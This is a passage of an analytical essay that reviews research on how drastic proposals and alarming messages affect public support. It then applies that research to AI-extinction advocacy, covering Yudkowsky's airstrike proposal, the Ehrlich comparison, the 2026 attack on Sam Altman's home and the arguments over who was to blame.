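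Some councils' climate emergency declarations are now being revoked or are under threat. Newcastle-under-Lyme's councillors voted to revoke theirs in July 2026 (Lepone, 2026, *Council calls off climate emergency declaration*), and Reform has promised to cancel the one in Sandwell, near Birmingham (Black Country Radio, *Reform to axe climate emergency declaration*). In North Northamptonshire, Reform councillors proposed to scrap the council's declaration in September. Leon Gibbs, who seconded the motion, objected to declaring an emergency while working towards a target 24 years away, and did not complain about tyranny or lockdowns (Barber, 2026, *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration*).

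Gibbs had found a real weakness, which campaigners had created by persuading councils to declare an "emergency" and so adopt a word they could not live up to. The practical loss is small, because councils can cut emissions or stop cutting them whether or not they have declared an emergency. The rhetoric probably did more damage, because it gave hostile politicians and broadcasters a steady supply of material for audiences who already distrusted climate policy. It is unclear how many undecided people it reached, since surveys like Gustafson and colleagues' could not separate the effect of the slogans from that of the party that used them.

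## Do drastic proposals cost a cause public support?

A drastic proposal probably reduces support for the person who makes it, and it may lead people who dislike the remedy to doubt the problem. There is little experimental evidence that it reduces support for more moderate campaigners, or that it helps them by making their demands look reasonable. Hardly any of the experiments tested a remedy as shocking as a threat of atomic war or forced sterilisation, so these conclusions are extrapolations from milder cases.

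### Solution aversion

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tried to explain why Republicans were much more sceptical than Democrats about climate science. They suspected that many Republicans were reacting more to the remedies they expected, such as taxes and regulation, than to the science.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Only 22 per cent of the Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free-market policy, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). The proposed policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.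 Liberals reacted similarly on violent home break-ins. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is very large, and the true effect is probably smaller. The experiments had samples of 120 to 188 people, according to Duke University. If half of a sample of 120 were Republicans, about 30 of them would have read each version, and the margin of error on the gap would be about 23 points either way.

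Dan Kahan and colleagues tested a closely related idea on a much larger sample, 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone judged the same scientific evidence on climate change, but some had first read about stricter emissions limits and others about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet. People with opposing political outlooks disagreed less about the evidence if they had read about geoengineering. The results, published in 2015, support Campbell and Kay's claim that the remedy affects how people judge the science, although the experiment was not a replication of theirs.

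Later work suggests that single messages rarely have large effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties, which is some evidence against theories that a message will work on one party and not the other.

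It is unclear how far solution aversion applies to drastic proposals. Nearly everyone dislikes forced sterilisation, so a campaigner who proposes it might make people of every party doubt the problem. But solution aversion probably also depends on whether people expect the remedy to be adopted if they accept that the problem is real. A Republican in 2014 had good reason to think that accepting climate science would lead to regulation. Probably few readers of *The Population Bomb* expected Congress to enact compulsory birth control, so readers could easily accept that famine was coming and still reject Ehrlich's answer to it.

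People may also think less of the person who proposes the remedy. In *Controversy matters*, researchers gave 2,453 Americans one of twelve versions of an opinion article by an invented scientist, Dr Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Dr Wilson either only described the danger, called for a law to warn the public, or called for a law to regulate and mandate solutions. Backing a solution made him more credible in some versions and less credible in one. In a similar experiment from 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues found that a climate scientist lost credibility in only one of six versions, in which he called for more nuclear power stations. Americans therefore seem fairly relaxed about scientists who campaign, but may find them less credible if they make a particular proposal. Ehrlich's proposals were much more objectionable than a nuclear power station, so they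 probably damaged his credibility more.

### Alarming messages

Campaigners who make drastic proposals nearly always make frightening forecasts too, so fear may explain part of the public's reaction. The best-known evidence that fear backfires comes from two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. In the first, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read an article about global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions. The apocalyptic ending made students more sceptical about global warming, especially those who strongly believed that the world is just.

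The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports that the second experiment had 45 volunteers. Half unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, a task meant to encourage the belief that the world is just. Everyone then watched a video of children in danger from global warming. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice became more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

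These samples are too small to support firm conclusions, as the researchers later accepted. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to measure the effect reliably, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, a plan for replications with 6,860 people.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a far larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned each person to one of eleven interventions or to a control group, which read a literary passage. One intervention aimed to arouse negative emotions about climate change. It had different effects on different outcomes:

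- It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, the largest gain from any of the eleven.
- It did not lower average support for climate policies, but it did lower support among people whose belief in climate change started below about 65 on a 100-point scale.
- It appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned for a planting charity by doing a tedious task with numbers.

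The drop in tree planting may have had more to do with impatience than fear, since the interventions that reduced it also took the longest. The fall in policy support matters more to campaigners because it occurred among the people they most need to persuade. The sample probably included few such people, since the average belief score was about 86.

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* analyses results for the same eleven interventions from 51,224 people in 60 countries, and finds no significant difference between liberals and conservatives in how their beliefs changed. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave climate sceptics newspaper articles about climate change. The 935 sceptics in the final sample moved slightly towards concern on average, by 0.072 standard deviations, which is roughly enough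 to take someone from the middle of the group to the 53rd percentile.

The evidence that fear helps is no stronger. An experiment published in 2018 found that a threatening message about climate change made people see more risk and intend to do more activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. It did not reproduce the main effects, according to FORRT, which keeps records of replications. Frightening messages probably attract attention, as the result on sharing suggests, but their average effect on what people believe seems small in either direction.

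### Extreme protest and the radical flank effect

The strongest evidence that radicals lose support concerns their actions rather than their proposals. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described six experiments on movements that included animal rights campaigners, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. Participants read about protesters who behaved moderately or did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme protest lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants who thought the protesters' behaviour was immoral felt less connected to them and identified with them less.

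Those experiments do not show how a radical group affects a separate, more moderate one. Two of the same researchers studied this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). Earlier research had mostly failed to separate a group's tactics from its agenda, so they varied the two independently.

Their climate experiment had 1,656 participants. Each read about an invented group called Climate Action Today, which wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Average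 support for Global Warming Warning, out of 100, was:

| What Climate Action Today wanted | It protested peacefully | It damaged property and threw stones |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year phase-out | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| An end to all fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Violence by the radical group raised support for the moderate one by about 4 points on average, and willingness to sign its petition or attend its event by a similar amount. Participants saw the moderates as less radical when the other group threw stones, and identified with them more. Participants' party made no significant difference. The violence did not reduce their support for climate policies in general, in contrast to the 2020 finding that extreme protest usually hurt the cause.

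The radical agenda had no such benefit. A campaigner who writes and lectures peacefully for an extreme remedy, as Russell and Ehrlich did, belongs in the bottom left of the table. Support for the moderates is 1.8 points higher there than in the top left, but this difference could easily be chance. If the four groups were about the same size, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5 or 6. A large effect on support for the moderates is therefore unlikely in either direction, at least under these conditions.

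The radical agenda did reduce support for the group that held it. Simpson and colleagues also ran an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 participants, in which a group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Demanding a complete end cut support for the group from 4.46 to 2.53 on a seven-point scale. Radical tactics, which included drenching delivery trucks in animal blood, cut support about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99.

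Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics affect the public's view of moderates more than agendas do because a group has actually carried out its tactics, whereas it may word its agenda for effect. Their categories do not quite fit a drastic proposal. The radical agendas they tested did not involve war or forced surgery, and the animal rights experiment counted advocating violence against farmers as a tactic, though it is speech. The public might therefore see a call for bombing or sterilisation as closer to violence than to an ambitious timetable. The experiment cannot settle this, because participants read about the violent language together with the blood and the blocked roads.

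Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar benefit for moderates during a real protest. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted no new oil and gas licences, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

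That is a small rise, and the protest may not have caused it. That year's UN climate conference opened in Egypt the day before the disruption began, and people who followed the news more closely that week would have heard more about both climate change and the motorway protest. The case also should not much encourage people with drastic proposals, because Just Stop Oil's demand was fairly moderate. Labour, then the main opposition party, adopted much the same policy on licences the following year.

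### Does an extreme demand make a lesser one look reasonable?

Campaigners often defend an extreme demand by saying that it makes a smaller one easier to accept. If people compare the two, a tax on large families should look mild after a proposal for compulsory sterilisation. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues tested something close to this. In the climate experiment, a demand for an immediate end to fossil fuels barely changed support for a moderate group that lobbied and organised petitions. In the animal rights experiment, participants identified a little more with the moderates after reading about a radical agenda, but did not support them significantly more. The difference in identification did not recur in the climate experiment, which was larger and had better measures.

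Psychologists have much better evidence for a sales technique known as the door in the face. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked American students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. Every student refused, but half agreed when they were then asked to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Among students asked only about the zoo trip, 17 per cent agreed. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and found the effect again in 2021.

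Cialdini and colleagues also tested why the technique worked. They told some students about the counselling but asked them only to take the zoo trip, and 25 per cent agreed, not many more than when the counselling wasn't mentioned. In a second experiment, a different person made the smaller request after the student had refused the large one. About 11 per cent agreed, compared with 32 per cent of students who heard only the small request. The technique seems to work mainly because people feel obliged to give something in return when the person asking backs down.

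Campaigning rarely has that structure. The radical and the moderate are usually different people, and in Cialdini's experiment the benefit disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Even when one campaigner makes both demands, the public has usually not negotiated with him. Ehrlich demanded compulsion if voluntary methods failed and then gave his readers sixteen mild points to put to politicians, but no reader had refused the first demand before seeing the milder points.

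Politicians and donors may react differently from survey participants, because they can reward moderates in order to isolate radicals. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied the funding of American civil rights groups from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donations to moderate groups rose as other Black activists became more militant. His study covers a far longer period than any of these experiments. But the militants changed their tactics as well as their demands, riots broke out in many cities during these years, and donors may have given more because civil rights had become a bigger issue. An extreme demand alone may move money or laws towards moderates, but Haines's evidence cannot separate its effect from these other influences.

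### Opponents' retellings and the passage of time

Participants in these experiments read a neutral account of each group, and nobody told them that the moderates secretly agreed with the radicals or were part of the same organisation. Real opponents try hard to make that connection. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents succeeded, the benefit to moderates would shrink and could become a loss. Their climate data contain a hint of this. Part of the benefit came from participants thinking that other people supported the moderates, and once the researchers accounted for that, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

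The timing probably also favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. Someone who reads a shocking quotation in March and hears from a moderate group in June may remember only that both belong to the same movement.

Most of these experiments measured opinion in the same session as the message. Even the survey about Just Stop Oil covered only a few weeks, whereas opponents have been quoting Ehrlich for 58 years. A statement that does a campaigner little harm this month could do much more later, if a government does something similar or the forecast behind it fails. It could also be forgotten, as most quotations presumably are.

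Research over longer periods has other gaps. The polls on the Green New Deal covered only four months. The study of vaccination after India's sterilisation campaign covered several years but does not show how people respond to a proposal that no government has carried out.

### Messages about AI

Research on AI warnings is newer, and much of it concerns alarm rather than drastic remedies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common objection to AI risk advocates, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and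 no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

This is good evidence against the objection as a claim about individuals, because the samples were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't settle whether such warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government department has a limited budget and staff, so it might neglect one risk to work on another even if the public worries about both.

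People may also become more worried without doing anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. It recommends talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, citing a message test with 1,063 people. This advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's findings on people's main worries. However, Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that campaign or advise on communication, and answers in a message test are a weak guide to whether people will join a campaign.

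Proposals to ban the most advanced AI do not seem to put most Americans off. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans found broad support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support these measures, but the survey cannot show which opinion came first. Fear of AI may lead people to want a ban, but people who already want strict regulation may also be readier to believe in the danger, as solution aversion would predict.

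In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until scientists had shown it to be safe or never built. The institute has an interest in that result, but the 2023 survey is consistent with it. If most people already like the remedy, solution aversion is unlikely to make them reject the warning, though it could affect people who expect a ban to cost them money or who distrust government.

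The effect of Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal is harder to judge. People who support a ban may not have thought about what governments should do if another country ignores it, and proposing to bomb that country could turn some of them against the ban itself. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that Yudkowsky would lose more support than groups that ask only for a treaty. But those groups would be more likely to lose support if opponents persuaded the public that any ban would lead to airstrikes.

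## How do critics of AI risk warnings use these precedents?

Critics who compare AI warnings to earlier ones tend to attack the forecast. They argue that famine and climate collapse did not happen when predicted, so extinction by AI probably won't either. In 2023 Pessimists Archive also compared the remedies, likening the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed to the coercion it blamed on Ehrlich. After a man allegedly firebombed the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026, some supporters of the AI industry also blamed AI risk advocates for violence.

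### Yudkowsky as the new Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive argued that Yudkowsky was as certain of catastrophe as Ehrlich had been, and as fatalistic, and that both men had drastic ideas about what to do. It said governments had acted on Ehrlich's ideas, which led to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

Pessimists Archive mainly used two quotations as evidence that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky were similarly certain. Ehrlich had said that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was that everyone on Earth would die. Both sound very sure, but only Yudkowsky's prediction was conditional, and he gave no date. Pessimists Archive also replaced his qualifier "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" with an ellipsis. The omission matters because he went on to explain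 how governments could change those circumstances.

A forecast without a date is hard to refute, and Pessimists Archive reasonably asked how long the world would have to survive before Yudkowsky admitted a mistake. He came closest to a date when he gave children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will start kindergarten in 2027 or 2028, but their survival would be weak evidence against him because he thought it fairly likely. He would be clearly wrong if a company built a superhumanly smart AI using roughly today's methods and people survived.

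Pessimists Archive also made a technical objection, which bears on the forecast more directly than anything about Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a powerful chess program. Pessimists Archive argued that chess has fixed rules and that a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, which nobody can do with the real world. This difference helps explain why machines mastered chess so early, but it doesn't show that they will fail at messier tasks.

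Pessimists Archive is mostly wrong to read Ehrlich and Yudkowsky as saying that people can do nothing except wait for death. Ehrlich gave his readers sixteen points to put to politicians, and Yudkowsky listed laws and agreements that he wanted at once. But Yudkowsky wrote soon afterwards that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die, and Ehrlich expected voluntary birth control to fail. Such pessimism makes a drastic remedy easier to recommend, because milder ones look useless.

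### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with immediate multinational agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that if intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Pessimists Archive wrote that he wanted governments to track chip sales and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. This summary omits the agreement, the country outside it and the word "willing", much as Lawson omitted Russell's condition.

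Putting the condition back does not make the proposal mild. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky wanted to enforce this one against countries that had not. He later conceded that this would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent. He had also written that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs, which is more alarming than anything Pessimists Archive quoted. (He explained that he meant the risk of retaliation by the country under attack, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first.)

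Whether Yudkowsky's remedy could be justified depends heavily on his forecast, as was true of Ehrlich's. Suppose, with invented figures, that bombing a data centre has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity. The expected loss is 5 per cent of everyone alive, so the strike saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who is nearly sure that the data centre will kill everyone can easily believe it would. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent has to believe that the strike would remove more than half of it, even though the builders could start again elsewhere.

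Russell's ultimatum is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal than anything in *The Population Bomb* is. Russell too wanted an alliance to control a dangerous technology, state its terms to the countries outside, and attack if they refused. Yudkowsky's version is fairer in that his ban had no exceptions for governments or armed forces, whereas the Baruch Plan let the Americans keep their bombs until they decided the time was right. But it is also more dangerous, because Russell wanted to make his threat while the Soviet Union could not reply with atomic bombs, and Yudkowsky would threaten a nuclear power if he had to.

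Some objections to Russell's proposal also apply to Yudkowsky's. An alliance that bombed other countries' data centres would be judging its own case, as Nicolson feared Russell's would. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce their policy well in advance because he thought unclear commitments had helped to start both world wars, but Kennan warned that governments find it humiliating to yield to public threats. Yudkowsky also wrote that threatening force and never having to use it is not very different morally from using it. He therefore could not easily use Blitz's defence of Russell, which relies on a moral difference between the two.

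### The step from Ehrlich to India and China

Pessimists Archive claimed that the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, with support from institutions such as the World Bank. The World Bank did encourage India's population programme, but there is very little evidence that Ehrlich influenced either government.

Critics could more easily defend the weaker claim that alarming forecasts from respected scientists may have made foreign donors more willing to tolerate coercion that Indian and Chinese leaders wanted for their own reasons. If so, a government might similarly use warnings of extinction from AI to excuse measures it already favoured, such as surveillance of its citizens. That fear is reasonable, but so far AI warnings have not been used to excuse anything comparable to the sterilisation camps.

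Pessimists Archive also extended the comparison to the people who had signed an open letter that month, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, likening them to Ehrlich's followers. The letter called for developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. It did not mention airstrikes, and Yudkowsky thought it far too weak. Pessimists Archive had a better argument against the letter itself, that delaying AI would also delay new drugs and people would die as a result. This is a real drawback of any pause, and readers can weigh it without deciding whether Yudkowsky resembles Ehrlich.

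### The commentaries of 2026

Issues & Insights attacked the forecast and called the forecasters a "doomsday cult". Besides Ehrlich, Thunberg and Coxon, its editorial in September cited President Jimmy Carter, who warned in 1977 that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Carter had said this would happen if demand kept rising by 5 per cent a year, which it did not, and he was asking Americans to use less. The editorial left out that condition and treated his warning as a failed prediction, pointing out that American reserves have since grown by 28 per cent.

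The American political writer Michael Lind (2026) argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that governments should rely mainly on existing laws, changed where necessary, and should reject both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a single technology. His advice is sensible for a faulty medical chatbot but much less helpful against a system that escapes everyone's control, because courts mostly act after the harm is done.

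Lind also claimed that President Trump and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, had both reached this conclusion. The post he quotes from Khan supports his claim less than he suggests. She wrote that AI companies have no exemption from existing law, but added that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". The headline's comparison with Covid is also awkward. The famines Ehrlich predicted never came, but the pandemic killed millions of people, so it is at most a precedent for overreacting to a real danger.

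The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Alexander, who co-wrote the April 2025 scenario "AI 2027", puts the chance at between one in five and one in three. In the autumn of 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and published a long essay on 23 November.

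Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a passage from the scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He then observes that 2027, the year the forecasters considered most likely, was about six weeks away. Readers could easily conclude that Alexander expected extinction in 2027, but in the quoted passage the killing happens in mid-2030, and 2027 is the year when AI overtakes human researchers. Pinker does mention that the forecasters' median dates were later. They could consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think a later date more likely than not.

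Alexander is also a poor match for Ehrlich, because by his own estimates humanity will probably survive. Pinker took his title from Tom Lehrer's comic 1959 song about nuclear war. It is an odd choice for an argument against alarm, because three years after the song came out, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to such a war.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

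Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of the driveway gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. He has pleaded not guilty to eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*). Federal prosecutors have charged him separately with offences involving explosives and an unregistered firearm (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

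Two days later someone fired a gun from a car near the house. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* counted this as a second attack on Altman. But OpenAI had said that the shooting was unrelated and that nothing indicated his home was the target (Fox News, 2026). Police charged two people with negligent discharge of a firearm.

The best evidence of Moreno-Gama's motive is a document that police say he was carrying. It was titled "Your Last Warning", advocated killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses, according to authorities quoted by Local News Matters (2026). According to the federal complaint, it also referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. If he wrote it, he connected the attack with a fear of extinction. Similar essays appeared on a Substack account in his name, but the FBI said in April that it still had work to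 do on that material.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis. She told the court that he had publicly supported "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and said that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In May Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but refused bail, citing his lengthy planning and the danger to the public. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel, in case he had an accomplice.

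At a hearing on 8 July, the defence attributed his actions to acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), though his lawyers were not pursuing it then. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. None of these hearings decided why he acted. Psychosis and a fear of AI could both explain his actions, since a delusional person can take up a real public argument.

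### Who blamed whom

On the Sunday after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes his post, along with replies pointing out that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without saying whose. Altman called the criticism of his industry understandable and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

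Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was irresponsible and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

The safety groups condemned the attack and denied responsibility, but by their own accounts Moreno-Gama had been in contact with them. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he posted on a Discord server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Anyone can join the server, and PauseAI said he was not a formal member. Stop AI, a separate protest group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after learning that it would. Stop AI also disclosed that it had removed its co-founders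 the previous year over "provocative statements regarding violence", so critics had some reason to worry about the movement's fringe.

Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, which encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, rejected the blame but conceded that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He said that preventing this takes constant effort.

AI risk arguments probably contributed to Moreno-Gama's fears, though he could have heard similar arguments from AI executives. The evidence does not show that an advocate gave him the idea of killing anyone. He discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company, so at least one of his models for violence came from outside the AI debate.

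Krishnan's charge is stronger than the claim about Ehrlich and India because Moreno-Gama took part in the movement's forums, whereas nobody has shown that the officials behind the sterilisation camps were following Ehrlich. It is weaker because PauseAI and Stop AI reject violence, while Ehrlich had recommended sterilising Indian fathers. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes falls between these positions. He wanted governments to use force under a treaty and has insisted on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, though a reader in the middle of a breakdown might not keep that distinction in mind.

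Some hostility to AI has little to do with fear of extinction. A few days before the firebombing, somebody shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police did not announce a motive, but opponents of data centres usually complain about electricity bills and noise.

Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. Experiments by Simpson and colleagues support this, but their participants read about two clearly separate groups. Krishnan, by contrast, used the word "doomers" for both a man with a firebomb and people who want a treaty.

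### Do earlier false alarms count against this one?

A list of failed predictions is weaker evidence against a new warning than it looks. Suppose that 5 out of 100 new technologies are dangerous, and that experts warn about all 5 and also about 20 harmless ones. A critic can truthfully say that 80 per cent of the warnings were false. Yet a technology that experts warn about has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous (5 in 25), compared with 5 per cent for new technologies in general. The warnings would be worthless only if experts were just as likely to warn about a harmless technology as a dangerous one.

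Such lists also leave out the warnings that proved right, such as chemists' 1974 warning that the gases in aerosol cans could damage the ozone layer. People can look back on a warning of human extinction only if it did not come true, so every past one would look like a false alarm even if several of the dangers had been serious.

The comparison with Ehrlich is more useful when it identifies a mistake AI forecasters might be repeating. Ehrlich extended a trend and underestimated how plant breeders, farmers and parents would respond. AI forecasters may likewise be underestimating how companies and governments will respond as the danger becomes clearer. An important difference is that Pessimists Archive credits innovation with preventing the famines, whereas innovation in AI is also the source of the feared danger.

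AI risk advocates can also reply that many people who build AI share their fear. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

The science writer Philip Ball quotes all three and is unimpressed. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on the public, because it makes the technology and its creators look extraordinarily powerful. Krishnan blamed the same language on the companies' critics. Ball's explanation may fit some executives, but it fits Hinton and Coxon poorly, since Hinton left Google to speak more freely and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. Ball is right that building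 AI does not make someone an expert on how a society would cope with it. But the developers do know how their systems work and how fast they are improving, and Ehrlich, who studied butterflies, had no comparable knowledge of wheat.

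## What do the precedents suggest for AI risk advocacy?

The precedents give AI risk advocates good reason to describe the use of force carefully, but little reason to hide that they have considered it. They also suggest that an advocate's wording matters much less than what governments later do in the name of AI safety.

### Five lessons

A reader could reasonably draw five lessons from the three campaigns, but some fit the record much better than others.

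| Lesson | Russell | Population | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents drop conditions when they quote | Strong: newspapers and Lawson left out his terms | Partial: Ehrlich's advice on India had no condition to drop | Strong: a headline left out Mazzucato's wish to avoid a lockdown |
| Readers take a listed option for an endorsement | Weak: he recommended the threat himself | Strong: Beck's charge against Holdren | Partial: Mazzucato was describing something she hoped to prevent |
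| Changing one's explanation costs more than the original statement | Partial: biographers suspected a cover-up, but he kept his influence | Poor: Ehrlich never retracted, and critics attacked him for it | Weak: Thunberg's deleted post drew new attention, at little cost |
| The worst damage comes when a state carries out the coercion | Untested: no government issued his ultimatum | Strong: India and China | Untested: no government suspended democracy for the climate |
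| A dated forecast tied to a drastic remedy discredits both | Untested: critics attacked the remedy alone | Strong: Ehrlich's famines | Partial: Thunberg's five years drew ridicule without any drastic remedy |

The precedents give the least support to the lesson about changing explanations. Russell was still leading the campaign against the bomb while he gave his contradictory accounts, and Ehrlich's consistency did not protect him from criticism. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) called him "never right but never in doubt". The precedents better support a narrower lesson, that advocates should not deny something anyone can look up.

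The lesson about state coercion rests on evidence from one movement, but it concerns by far the largest losses. Western supporters of population control probably could not have stopped Sanjay Gandhi, but they could have condemned him. Instead, the president of the World Bank praised India's political will, and the United Nations later gave Indira Gandhi a prize. AI risk advocates would face a similar choice if a friendly government used the danger of AI as an excuse to jail researchers or attack a rival. They would lose an ally by condemning it early, but doing so would probably protect them better than any careful phrasing.

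The other lessons are easier to follow. An advocate can state the condition before the threat, where a journalist is less likely to cut it. Someone who mentions a remedy in order to reject it can do so in a single sentence, so that a scan of the passage, like the ones that embarrassed Holdren, would include the rejection.

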